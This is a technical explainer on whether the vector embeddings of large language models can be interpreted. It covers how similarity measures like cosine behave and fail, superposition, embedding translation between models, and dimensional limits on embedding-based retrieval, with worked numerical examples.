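# Can the vector embeddings of large language models be made interpretable, and what could replace them?

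## What is an embedding, and what would it mean to interpret one?

An embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word, a text or some other item so that a computer can calculate with it. Every large language model depends on embeddings. Meta's Llama 3 uses 4,096 numbers per word and OpenAI's GPT-3 uses 12,288, according to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of*. Nobody can tell from reading such a list whether it represents "dog" or "chair". Early word embeddings were easier to interpret because researchers picked the features by hand and scored each word on them. "Dog", for example, scored high on "furry" and low on "metallic". Neural networks now learn the numbers during training, and the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick told the magazine that they seem to be "a grab bag of stuff".

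The word "embedding" can refer to three kinds of vector. A token embedding is the fixed vector that a model looks up for a word, or a piece of a word, before any processing. An activation is a vector that the model computes at one layer and one position as it processes text, so it depends on the surrounding text. A text embedding is a single vector for a whole sentence or document, used mostly for search and comparison. A finding about one kind may not hold for the others.

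### One sentence through a transformer

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Every token has a number in the model's vocabulary, and that number identifies one row of a large table. The row is the token embedding. If "bank" is a single token, it gets the same row in "The river bank flooded" as in "The central bank raised rates".

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the account of their parts by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, is the one most interpretability researchers use. At each position the token embedding becomes the starting value of a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer takes in the current vector, computes a new one from it and adds the two:

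new vector = old vector + layer(old vector)

The model alternates between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information between positions. It has several parallel heads, and each head assigns a weight to every token so far, multiplies those tokens' vectors by a matrix, takes the weighted sum, multiplies that by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. At "bank", a head might put most of its weight on "river" in one sentence and on "central" in the other. An MLP layer then processes each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. After a few layers, the vectors for "bank" in the two sentences differ. These later vectors are called activations.

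The unembedding, at the top of the model, is a matrix that turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model assigns a higher probability of coming next to tokens with higher scores, so after "The river bank" the token "flooded" should score higher than "lent".

The running vector therefore starts as an entry for the current token and ends as a prediction of the next. Elhage and Nanda's team illustrates this with a transformer that has no layers. Its token embedding goes straight to the unembedding, so it can at best learn which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". The team prefers not to call the residual stream an embedding, because much of it can concern tokens other than the one at that position.

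### From activations to a text embedding

A transformer produces one vector per token, but a search engine needs one per document, so embedding models reduce the token vectors to one, a step called pooling. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) describes a model that averages the last layer's activations over all positions. In *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues at Alibaba add an end-of-text token and keep only the activation there, because only that position can attend to the whole text. Their three models produce vectors of 1,024, 2,560 and 4,096 numbers, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Embedding 2* produces vectors of up to 3,072.

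Pooling alone produces a vector suited to predicting the next token rather than comparing sentences. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) points out that next-token training pulls an activation towards the vector of the correct next token and away from all the others. This training never compares whole sentences, and two sentences with the same meaning can have different likely next words.

So developers train the model further, on pairs of texts. The survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, gives contrastive learning as the near-universal recipe. The model embeds a query, one text that belongs with it (the positive) and several that do not (the negatives). With s₊ for the query's similarity to the positive, sᵢ for its similarity to each negative, and a small number τ, the "temperature", that sharpens the contrast,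 the loss is:

loss = −log [ e^(s₊/τ) / ( e^(s₊/τ) + Σ e^(sᵢ/τ) ) ]

Suppose, for example, that τ is 0.1, the positive scores 0.8, and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1. The fraction in brackets is then 0.88 and the loss about 0.13. If the nearer negative's score falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the loss drops to about 0.003. The negative at 0.1 had almost no effect on the loss, which is why developers look for "hard" negatives, texts that resemble a right answer but are wrong.

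For Qwen3 Embedding, the developers used another Qwen3 model to generate about 150 million training pairs, then kept about 12 million high-quality ones for a second round of training. Other developers pair titles with articles, questions with answers, or posts with their comments. The choice of pairs determines what counts as "similar". A model trained on questions and answers, for example, will place a question close to its answer even though the two differ in meaning.

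### Distances, and what a rotation does to them

The similarity s in that loss is a single number computed from two vectors. The dot product, a·b, multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, cos θ = a·b / (|a||b|), and so depends only on the angle θ between the vectors. Euclidean distance, |a − b|, is the ordinary straight-line distance. Multiplying out its square ties the three together:

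|a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2 a·b

Developers often scale text embeddings to length 1. The squared distance between two embeddings is then 2 − 2cos θ, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 2 for perpendicular ones and 4 for opposite ones. Distance falls as cosine rises, so both measures rank a vector's neighbours in the same order. Activations vary in length, so the choice of measure can change that order. For example, (3, 0) has a higher cosine with (1, 0) than (0.8, 0.6) does (1 versus 0.8), but it is also farther away (2 versus about 0.63).

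None of these measures depends on where the axes are. Here are three invented word vectors in two dimensions, before and after a rotation of 45 degrees:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| cat | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.14, 0.99) |
| chair | (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) |

Dog and cat have a cosine of 0.8 in both columns, dog and chair have a cosine of 0, and every distance is the same, but every coordinate has changed. Before the rotation, the first coordinates of dog, cat and chair were 1, 0.8 and 0, so someone might reasonably label that coordinate "animal". After the rotation, dog and chair have the same first coordinate and cat has a different one. The animal direction still exists, but it now runs diagonally, along (0.71, 0.71), and the dot products of the three words with it are still 1, 0.8 and 0.

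The same holds in 4,096 dimensions. A rotation matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I, so Ra·Rb = a·b for any two vectors, and rotating the whole space doesn't change a contrastive loss based on cosines. The loss is therefore no lower for a solution with "animal" on an axis than for the countless rotations of it without. This is the basic reason a single coordinate usually means nothing by itself, even where a direction is meaningful.

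The same argument applies inside a transformer. If you rotate the residual stream and make matching rotations to every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model behaves as before. *ARO* (2026) shows that this equivalence is exact for models that use RMSNorm, a normalisation step that divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) notes that LayerNorm, an older step, breaks the equivalence because it subtracts the average coordinate and then rescales each coordinate by its own factor.

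### Why some coordinates stand out anyway

In real models, a few coordinates are special. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates, and found that 20 to 60 of them reached extreme values in a typical layer. These outliers remained when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that has no preferred axes. They then randomly rotated the trained model, and its loss barely changed. The model doesn't need those axes to compute its function, so something in training must have favoured them. They suspected Adam, the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), because it scales its steps separately for each coordinate.

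Caples and Neuhaus tested the suspicion in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* (2024). They trained the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum, and tracked excess kurtosis, a statistic that is near 0 when no coordinate stands out. It passed 100 with Adam and stayed around 0 with the other method. Singh (2026) explains the mathematics in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*. Adam squares each coordinate of the gradient, and squaring and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring.

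Normalisation probably does contribute to outliers in larger models, though. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that replacing Adam with Muon, an optimiser without per-coordinate scaling, was not enough to remove them from a model of 1.4 billion parameters. They had kept Adam for the token embeddings, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Excess kurtosis fell to 0.04, from 1,818.56 under standard training, only when they also gave the normalisation one shared scale and added a learned matrix next to the token embeddings.

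The largest coordinates in a vector can be a poor place to start interpreting it, because they don't always represent concepts. In Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, coordinate 1423 is very large for most tokens, whatever the text. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that such coordinates control the scale of the others. A huge value increases the root-mean-square that RMSNorm divides by, which shrinks all the other coordinates. A tiny weight (0.006 in one case, where 1 is typical) then almost eliminates the huge value itself.

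Developers also deliberately train some embedding models to put the most useful information in the first coordinates. This lets users of the Qwen3 and Gemini embedding models ask for a shorter vector, but it doesn't make the first coordinates easier to interpret.

### More features than dimensions

Finding the right rotation of the space isn't enough to make an embedding interpretable, because of superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is some property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions, so the extra features have to overlap with others.

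*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest interesting case, in which two numbers store three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each pair of directions has a dot product of −½. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the dot products of the resulting vector with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative values to zero, as the common ReLU unit in a neural network does, gives 1, 0 and 0, which are exactly the strengths of the three features.

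Features interfere with each other when they occur together. With the first two both at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so each of the two appears at half its real strength. With all three at strength 1, the vectors cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish this from all three being absent. The scheme works well if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Most properties of text are sparse; few sentences mention a dog, for example. With thousands of dimensions, there is also room for a great many almost perpendicular directions, which keeps the interference small.

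Space in a transformer's residual stream is likely to be scarce because all the MLP neurons pass on their results through it. Elhage and Nanda's team point out that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one.

### Four things "interpretable" can mean

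The most literal sense of interpretability is readable dimensions, where every coordinate has a name, such as "furry" or "metallic". A less demanding sense is explaining a similarity score, which doesn't require knowing what each coordinate stands for. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that scores the similarity of "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" at 0.76, then breaks the score down into the shared concepts that raise it and the mismatch in number that lowers it.

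Someone else may want readable contents, meaning what can be learned about a text from its vector alone, such as its language, the people it names or whether it contains a negation. The remaining sense concerns causal role, meaning how changing the vector while the model is running affects the output. This sense suits activations best, because a finished text embedding has no later layers to influence and can only affect what a search engine or other program does with it.

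Success in one sense doesn't guarantee success in the next. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. At the lowest level, a decoder can predict the feature from the vector better than a guess made without the vector. At a higher level, altering the feature changes the model's behaviour through the claimed mechanism. At the highest, the explanation correctly predicts cases that were not used to build it. A vector may well hold information that no later layer uses, so a method can correctly identify what the vector contains without showing that it affects the model's behaviour.

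A method for interpreting embeddings has to be judged on its readability (whether a person can follow the result), faithfulness (whether the result is true of what the vector holds or does), completeness (how much it leaves out) and usefulness (whether it lets people do something they couldn't do before). These goals conflict. Opitz and colleagues describe a method that splits a similarity score among pairs of words, with parts that add up to within 0.001 of the total for a score of 0.618, but they warn that no method in the field is guaranteed to be faithful. Embeddings whose coordinates are answers to yes-or-no questions about the text are about as readable as a vector can get, but so far they have tended to be worse at comparing texts.

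## What does the distance between two embeddings measure, and what does it miss?

The distance between two text embeddings measures how alike the texts are, in whatever sense of "alike" the training pairs define. It captures little else because it is a single number. A vector of length 1 with 4,096 coordinates has 4,095 degrees of freedom, and knowing its cosine with one other vector removes only one of them. Very different sentences can therefore have the same cosine with "The dog bit the postman". For example, a sentence about a cat biting the postman and one about the postman biting the dog might both have a cosine of 0.8 with it, and that number wouldn't show whether the animal or the roles had changed.

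Distance is also symmetric, so it misses the direction of many relations between sentences. "A dog is barking" entails "An animal is making a noise", but the reverse doesn't hold. The distance is the same both ways, so no cut-off on distance can separate the valid inference from the invalid one. Distance can also miss negation. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" contradict each other, but they share a topic and nearly all their words, so a model that groups texts by topic will tend to put them close together.

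### Human similarity judgements are not distances either

In the 1970s, psychologists usually modelled similarity as closeness between points in a space. A distance must obey three rules: nothing is closer to an item than the item itself, the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, and the direct route is never longer than a detour (the triangle inequality, d(a,c) ≤ d(a,b) + d(b,c)). In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) argued that human judgements of similarity fit none of these rules well.

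In one experiment, 69 Israeli students saw 21 pairs of countries and chose the order in which they would rather compare each pair. For example, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 preferred the reverse. In every pair, most students put the less prominent country first. This could be a habit of speech, so two more groups of 77 rated the similarity of the same pairs on a 20-point scale, with the order reversed between groups. On average, the ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first. Similarly, in a test with block letters flashed on a screen, people mistook a letter for a larger one that contains it, such as F for E, 17.1% of the time, and made the opposite mistake 12.4% of the time.

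Tversky illustrated the problem with the triangle inequality using an example borrowed from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are hardly similar. Embeddings limit how dissimilar Jamaica and Russia can be if each is close to Cuba. If Jamaica and Cuba have a cosine of 0.8, and so do Cuba and Russia, each angle is about 37 degrees. The angle between Jamaica and Russia is then at most 74 degrees, so their cosine is at least 0.28. The mismatch arises because people switch from comparing geography to comparing politics, while a single fixed distance has to combine the two.

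Tversky noted that such examples don't strictly refute the triangle inequality. Ratings show which pairs are more similar, but not by how much. Adding the same constant to every dissimilarity keeps that order, and a large enough constant will always make the inequality hold.

Another psychologist, Carol Krumhansl, replied in 1978 that a spatial model could survive if judged dissimilarity also depended on how crowded the space is around each item:

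judged dissimilarity of a to b = d(a,b) + α · density(a) + β · density(b)

Suppose North Korea and China are 2 apart, the density is 1 around North Korea and 4 around China, α is 0.5 and β is 0.2. The dissimilarity of North Korea to China is then 2 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 3.3, and that of China to North Korea is 2 + 2 + 0.2 = 4.2. The judgement is asymmetric although the underlying distance is not. But the formula can't explain the Jamaica example, because a detour through Cuba adds density terms for Cuba, so the direct route still can't be longer than the detour.

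*Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) extends Tversky's objection to modern networks, which compare vectors by dot product almost everywhere. But symmetry is a property of the comparison, not of the vectors. An attention head, for example, multiplies two vectors by different matrices before taking their dot product, so swapping them changes the score. Tversky's results are evidence against using plain distance as a model of human judgement, but they don't establish how much information a vector contains.

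### The same predictions with different cosines

Cosine has another problem. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies a kind of model used to recommend films. The model learns a vector for each user and each item, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

Take two items, (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0, and a user at (0.6, 0.3). The predictions are 0.9 for the first item and 0.3 for the second. Now multiply the first coordinate of every item by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3:

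| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Item 2 | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
| User | (0.6, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.3) |
| Predictions | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.9 and 0.3 |
| Cosine of the items | 0 | 0.8 |

The model makes the same predictions, but two unrelated items have become close neighbours. Shrinking the items' first coordinate by a factor of 3 instead would give a cosine of −0.8. In general, stretching that coordinate by a factor of s gives a cosine of (s² − 1)/(s² + 1), which can be any number between −1 and 1.

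The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. If the rows of U are the users and the rows of B are the items, the predictions are UBᵀ. Stretching the axes multiplies U by a diagonal matrix D and B by its inverse, and the two cancel:

(UD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = U D D⁻¹ Bᵀ = UBᵀ

The dot products between items are now BD⁻²Bᵀ, where the D⁻² does not cancel. A rotation, by contrast, changes neither the predictions nor the cosines.

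The penalty that developers add to keep the weights small determines whether training leaves this freedom. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two learned matrices, D cancels there too and the cosines stay arbitrary. Steck and colleagues show that in the extreme case with as many dimensions as items, one permitted choice of D gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0.

Penalising the user vectors and the item vectors separately removes the freedom to stretch an axis. If the squared first coordinates add up to u over all users and b over all items, then after a stretch by s that axis adds s²b + u/s² to the penalty. This sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens for only one amount of stretching. The resulting cosines are unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of meaning. They also cite earlier work in which penalising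 the product predicted new data better, so developers have a reason to prefer the version that leaves cosines arbitrary.

Training on cosine itself also removes the freedom, because any stretch then changes the predictions. Contrastive training of text embeddings usually does this, so the result is much less of a problem for search engines than the paper's title suggests. The proofs cover only linear models, and the extension to deep networks is a conjecture.

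One part of a language model does have the same form. Its final scores are dot products between the last activation and the rows of the unembedding. The normalisation step just before this usually multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a learned weight. If the model doesn't reuse the unembedding as its token embedding table, dividing one of those weights by 3 and multiplying the matching column of the unembedding by 3 leaves every next-token probability unchanged but changes the cosines between its rows. These cosines therefore partly reflect the penalty used in training, which is one motive for the "causal inner product", a rescaled measure discussed later with concept directions.

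### When every pair looks alike

Cosine can also fail because the vectors lie in a narrow cone, a condition called anisotropy. For example, the vectors (20, 1, 0) and (20, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.998 because they share a large first coordinate. Without that coordinate, their cosine is 0.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports that in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, two random sentences have an average cosine of 0.996 and a single coordinate holds 41% of the variance. Parupudi compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models and seven datasets, scoring each measure by its rank correlation with human labels (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none). On the ten models where no coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, the best alternative to cosine scored an average of 0.001 higher. On the other nine, the average gain was 0.055, and the best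 measures were ones that limit the influence of a single large coordinate, for example by comparing only the rank order of the coordinates.

When Parupudi deleted the ten directions with the most variance from the crowded models, cosine's average correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives lost 87% of their advantage over cosine. Deleting ten random directions removed only 10% of that advantage. Deleting the highest-variance directions slightly hurt the well-spread models, where those directions carry useful information.

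Most of the crowded models were language models without contrastive training, but E5-Mistral is crowded despite it, and multilingual BERT is well spread without it. Anyone who averages a language model's activations and compares them by cosine should check the spread first. For most embedding models sold for search, crowding (anisotropy) is no longer a good objection to cosine.

*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) proposes an alternative to cosine that divides the dot product by the largest size it could reach if the coordinates of both vectors were sorted. The score is 1 whenever the coordinates of two vectors have the same rank order, even if the vectors point in different directions. Ai reports that this score agrees with human similarity ratings better than cosine does on 11 models. Parupudi's results suggest that the gains from using rank order should be largest for models with crowded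 embeddings and close to zero for models with well-spread ones.

Rank order also depends on the axes, which a contrastive loss leaves arbitrary. The invented vectors for "cat" and "chair" in the previous section, (0.8, 0.6) and (0, −1), score −0.75 on Ai's measure. The 45-degree rotation changes their score to −1 but leaves their cosine at −0.6. Sorting coordinates can help where training has made some axes special, but otherwise it has no firm meaning.

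Word frequency also distorts cosine. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared BERT's activations for the same word in pairs of sentences, such as "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". They counted a cosine above 0.8 as "same meaning", the threshold that worked best on the training data. For the most frequent words, people judged that 54% of the pairs had the same meaning, but only 25% had a cosine above the threshold. The activations of a frequent word spread over a larger region, so two uses with the same meaning can lie further apart. However, adding frequency to a regression that predicts human ratings raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%. BERT dates from 2018, so these numbers may not hold for current models.

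### Tests with known right answers

Logical inference is a stricter test than human similarity ratings, because two texts can be alike in many respects. Two of Parupudi's datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, contain pairs of sentences labelled by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Entailment counted as 1 and everything else as 0, so a good measure has to score a contradiction below a valid inference even when the sentences share most of their words. On the crowded models, cosine's correlation with the labels was 0.496 for graded similarity but only 0.121 for inference. Yes-or-no labels limit how high such a correlation can go, but that limit is far above 0.121. The best of the other measures improved on cosine by 0.058. All 19 measures are symmetric, so none could represent the direction of an inference.

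The correct distance between physical quantities is even harder to dispute, since 1 metre and 100 centimetres are the same length. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) embedded phrases such as "5 meters" and "8 meters" with 24 models, including Qwen3 Embedding. For each phrase, they checked whether the model ranked the others by their true distance from it. Their score, Kendall's τ, is roughly the percentage of comparisons in the right order minus the percentage in the wrong order. The average score was 35.8. The best model scored 50.3, which means it got about three-quarters of the comparisons right, while guessing would get half.

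Larger and newer models were no better on the whole. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 37.2, slightly below the 0.6-billion-parameter version, which scored 38.4. In both of the models that Opitz and Michail examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", presumably because 2.5 and 7.5 both contain a decimal point and a 5. They tested this explanation on 50 random integers and 50 random decimals. In 19 of the 24 models, similarity followed the spelling of the numbers, either by character or by token, more closely than their values.

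### Is the information missing, or only hidden from the distance?

A low score may mean that the vectors don't contain the quantity, or that they contain it in a form that cosine largely misses. Opitz and Michail tried to determine which was true with a linear probe, a simple regression that predicts something from a vector. They took the absolute difference between two embeddings at each coordinate and fitted the regression to learn how much weight each coordinate should get. On held-out pairs, the average score rose from 33.4 to 36.4. One model, e5-large-v2, gained 12.3 points and reached 48.1, so its embeddings contained some information that cosine missed. Five of the 24 models got worse, and none scored above 52. Opitz and Michail conclude that poor calibration of the similarity measure does not explain the low scores.

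Their probe is narrow, however. Suppose a quantity equals the sum of two coordinates. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have the same sum, while the sums of (0, 0) and (1, 1) differ by 2. Both pairs have the absolute difference (1, 1), so no weighting of those differences can distinguish the pairs. A regression on each vector separately would recover the sum exactly. Since meaningful directions usually run diagonally to the axes, the experiment shows that reweighting the coordinates won't fix the distance, but it is weaker evidence that the embeddings lack the quantity.

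The evidence for hidden information is stronger for grammar. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, used each of four models from the BERT family to make three vectors of each sentence: the average over all tokens, the vector of a special token that stands for the whole sentence, and the vector of a random token. They then trained linear classifiers on each kind of vector for 216 language tasks.

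In the model Electra, the average vector was almost perpendicular to the special token's vector, yet the two did about equally well on morphology, syntax and semantics. The random token's vector was very close to the average but did much worse. In RoBERTa, the average and the special token's vector were close together, but their scores on individual tasks were far apart.

Nastase and Merlo also trained a small network to find the pattern of phrases in a sentence from its vector, using 4,004 sentences with 14 patterns. The network compressed each 768-number vector to 5 numbers. With Electra, a network trained on one kind of vector also worked on the others, so the vectors held the same structure in the same form even though they were almost perpendicular. With DeBERTa, the network couldn't reliably find the pattern in any kind of vector.

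Nastase and Merlo's comparisons are unusual, though, because they are between different kinds of vector for the same sentence, whereas a search engine compares the same kind of vector for different sentences. Adding one fixed vector to every embedding of a given kind would change their cosines with the other kinds but not the straight-line distances among them. A near-zero cosine between two kinds of vector may therefore reflect little more than such a shift. Nastase and Merlo's results do show that a low cosine doesn't prove that two vectors hold different information.

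### What a whole pattern of distances contains

Two embedding models typically give the same text vectors with a cosine near 0, because each model's axes are arbitrary. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless built vec2vec, which translates one model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both models (*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*).

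The translator is trained on embeddings of a million passages from one model and a million different passages from the other. A second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to produce vectors that the second network can't distinguish. With only this training, the translator could produce a plausible vector for the wrong text. The training therefore also requires that a vector translated there and back return to where it started, and that the dot products between vectors stay the same after translation.

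Jha and colleagues tested the system by translating embeddings of new texts and finding the nearest real embedding among 8,192. On text like the training data, the nearest one belonged to the right text in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. A few pairs matched perfectly without any translation, so their perfect scores are weak evidence that the system works. But translating from Stella, a model based on BERT, to GTR, which is based on a different network called T5, raised the match rate from zero to 100% (rounded).

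A simpler method makes it easier to see why this is possible. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, begins by grouping each model's embeddings into clusters and calculating the cosine between every pair of cluster centres. Suppose the known model has clusters for cookery, football and law:

| Known model | Cosine | Unknown model | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| cookery–football | 0.5 | Y–Z | 0.5 |
| football–law | 0.3 | X–Z | 0.3 |
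| cookery–law | 0.1 | X–Y | 0.1 |

All three numbers fit only if X is law, Y is cookery and Z is football. These numbers are invented. Real clusters match only approximately, so Dar repeats the procedure several times and combines the results. Dar then describes each text by the list of its cosines with the matched clusters, which can be compared between the models. Using these lists, Dar pairs each text from one model with the average of its nearest neighbours from the other, finds the rotation that best fits these pairs, and refines it by repeating the matching. This works about as well as vec2vec or better, runs on an ordinary processor, and uses 60,000 embeddings where vec2vec used 2 million.

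A rotation preserves every distance, so its success in aligning the two models' embeddings means that the models arrange texts in nearly the same way. That arrangement may not reflect meaning alone, because differences in vocabulary, style or length could shape both spaces in the same way and make them easier to align.

Vec2vec can also fail on unfamiliar text. On hospital records, its translation from GTR to a model called E5 found the right record only 1% of the time, even though the translated vectors had an average cosine of 0.82 with the correct ones. Anyone who checked only the cosine would think the translation had worked. Other pairs of models did much better on the same records, with Granite to GTR reaching 60%.

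A vector can be recovered in full from its distances to enough known landmarks, even though a single distance discards almost everything about it. In the invented two-dimensional space of the previous section, "dog" is (1, 0) and "cat" is (0.8, 0.6). If an unknown vector has a dot product of 0 with "dog" and −0.6 with "cat", its first coordinate must be 0 and its second −1, which makes it "chair". With 4,096 dimensions, 4,096 linearly independent landmarks are enough to recover every coordinate.

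Recovering the coordinates is still not the same as reading them. Well-chosen landmarks can help with that too, because the difference between two similarities is itself a dot product:

a·p − a·q = a·(p − q)

Let p be the embedding of "The dog bit the postman" and q that of "The postman bit the dog". The two sentences have the same words, so p − q depends mainly on who bit whom. Subtracting a new sentence's similarity to q from its similarity to p measures its position along that direction. This only works if the model gives the two sentences different vectors and encodes who acts on whom in a similar way in other sentences.

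## Does the number of dimensions limit what distances can express?

Suppose each document is a point, a query is another point, and a search engine returns the k documents nearest to the query. With too few dimensions, the search engine can never return some sets of k documents. For example, if three documents lie on a line at 1, 2 and 3, the nearest pair is 1 and 2 for any query to the left of 2, and 2 and 3 for any query to the right. No query returns 1 and 3. In a plane, the three documents can form a triangle, and then every pair is the nearest pair for some query.

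If a few thousand dimensions are also too few for real collections, some searches will fail with any embedding model, however well its developers train it.

### A bound from packing spheres

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a lower bound on the number of dimensions. They scale all vectors to length 1 and require a margin γ, which means that every document in the wanted set must have a dot product with the query at least 2γ higher than every other document. If n documents in d dimensions allow this for every possible set of k, then

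C(n,k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and so d ≥ ln C(n,k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. The proof shows that different sets need queries that are some distance apart, and then counts how many such queries fit:

1. Take two different sets, A and B, with queries a and b. Pick a document x that is only in A and a document y that is only in B. The margin gives a·(x − y) ≥ 2γ and b·(y − x) ≥ 2γ.
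2. Adding these gives (a − b)·(x − y) ≥ 4γ. Since x and y have length 1, they are at most 2 apart, so a and b must be at least 2γ apart.
3. Balls of radius γ around all the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
4. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so there is room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d balls, which is (1 + 1/γ)^d.

With 46 documents there are 1,035 possible pairs. For γ = 0.1, the bound is ln 1,035 / ln 11 = 6.94 / 2.40 ≈ 2.9, so at least 3 dimensions are needed. To find how many are needed in practice, Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly by gradient descent, without a language model, until every query ranked the right pair highest. With 11 dimensions this first failed at 42 documents, and with 12 dimensions at 47, so 46 documents needed 12 dimensions.

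At the same margin, γ = 0.1, the bound requires at least 6,177 dimensions for sets of 1,000 from a billion documents. That is more than the 4,096 of the largest embeddings in common use, but no number of dimensions could achieve this margin for every set. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) show in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that, in a large collection, no embedding can keep the gap between wanted and unwanted documents above about 1/√k for every set of k documents. For k = 1,000 that is 0.03, while γ = 0.1 requires a gap of 0.2.

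### A simple test that embedding models fail

Weller and colleagues turned the case of 46 documents into a plain-English test called LIMIT. Each document lists things that one person likes, and each query asks who likes a particular thing, such as "Who likes Quokkas?". Each query has exactly two right answers, and the 1,000 queries cover nearly all the pairs among the 46 people. Other items, from a pool of 1,850, pad every list to the same length of just under 50 items. The full version adds 49,954 people who are never a right answer.

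| System | Right answers in the top 2 (46 documents) | Right answers in the top 100 (50,000 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding, 4,096 dimensions | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| Gemini Embedding, 3,072 dimensions | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| Promptriever, 4,096 dimensions | 54.3% | 18.9% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, many vectors per text | 83.5% | 54.8% |
| BM25, keyword search | 97.8% | 93.6% |

BM25 is a decades-old formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query. It did almost perfectly here because the queries repeat the documents' wording. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 38.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt, answered every query correctly.

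With embeddings cut to 64 dimensions, the single-vector models put 7% to 10% of the right answers in the top two on the small version, where guessing gets 4%. Even a 64-dimension model that Weller and colleagues trained on the test queries reached only 90%, although 12 dimensions are enough to separate the 46 people when the vectors can be adjusted freely.

### How many dimensions are enough?

A shortage of dimensions can't explain why models with 4,096 of them fail LIMIT. LIMIT has only 1,850 items, so giving each person a vector with one coordinate per item, set to 1 if the person likes the item and 0 otherwise, would answer every query perfectly. With vectors scaled to length 1, a person who likes 48 items would score 1/√48, or about 0.14, on a query for any of those items and 0 on a query for any other.

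If the margin can be arbitrarily small, far fewer dimensions will do. Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, give a short proof that five are enough for LIMIT. Number the documents 1, 2, 3 and so on, and represent document t by the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). Suppose the right answers are documents 3 and 7. The polynomial

−(t − 2.5)(t − 3.5)(t − 6.5)(t − 7.5)

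is positive at 3 and 7 and negative at every other whole number. Multiplied out, it has five coefficients. If those are the query vector, its dot product with document t is the value of the polynomial at t, so documents 3 and 7 come first. This works for any pair among any number of documents. The first coordinate is 1 for every document and can't affect the ranking, which leaves four dimensions, or 2k in general. Wang and colleagues derive the same number from the geometry of polytopes, with one more dimension for cosine similarity.

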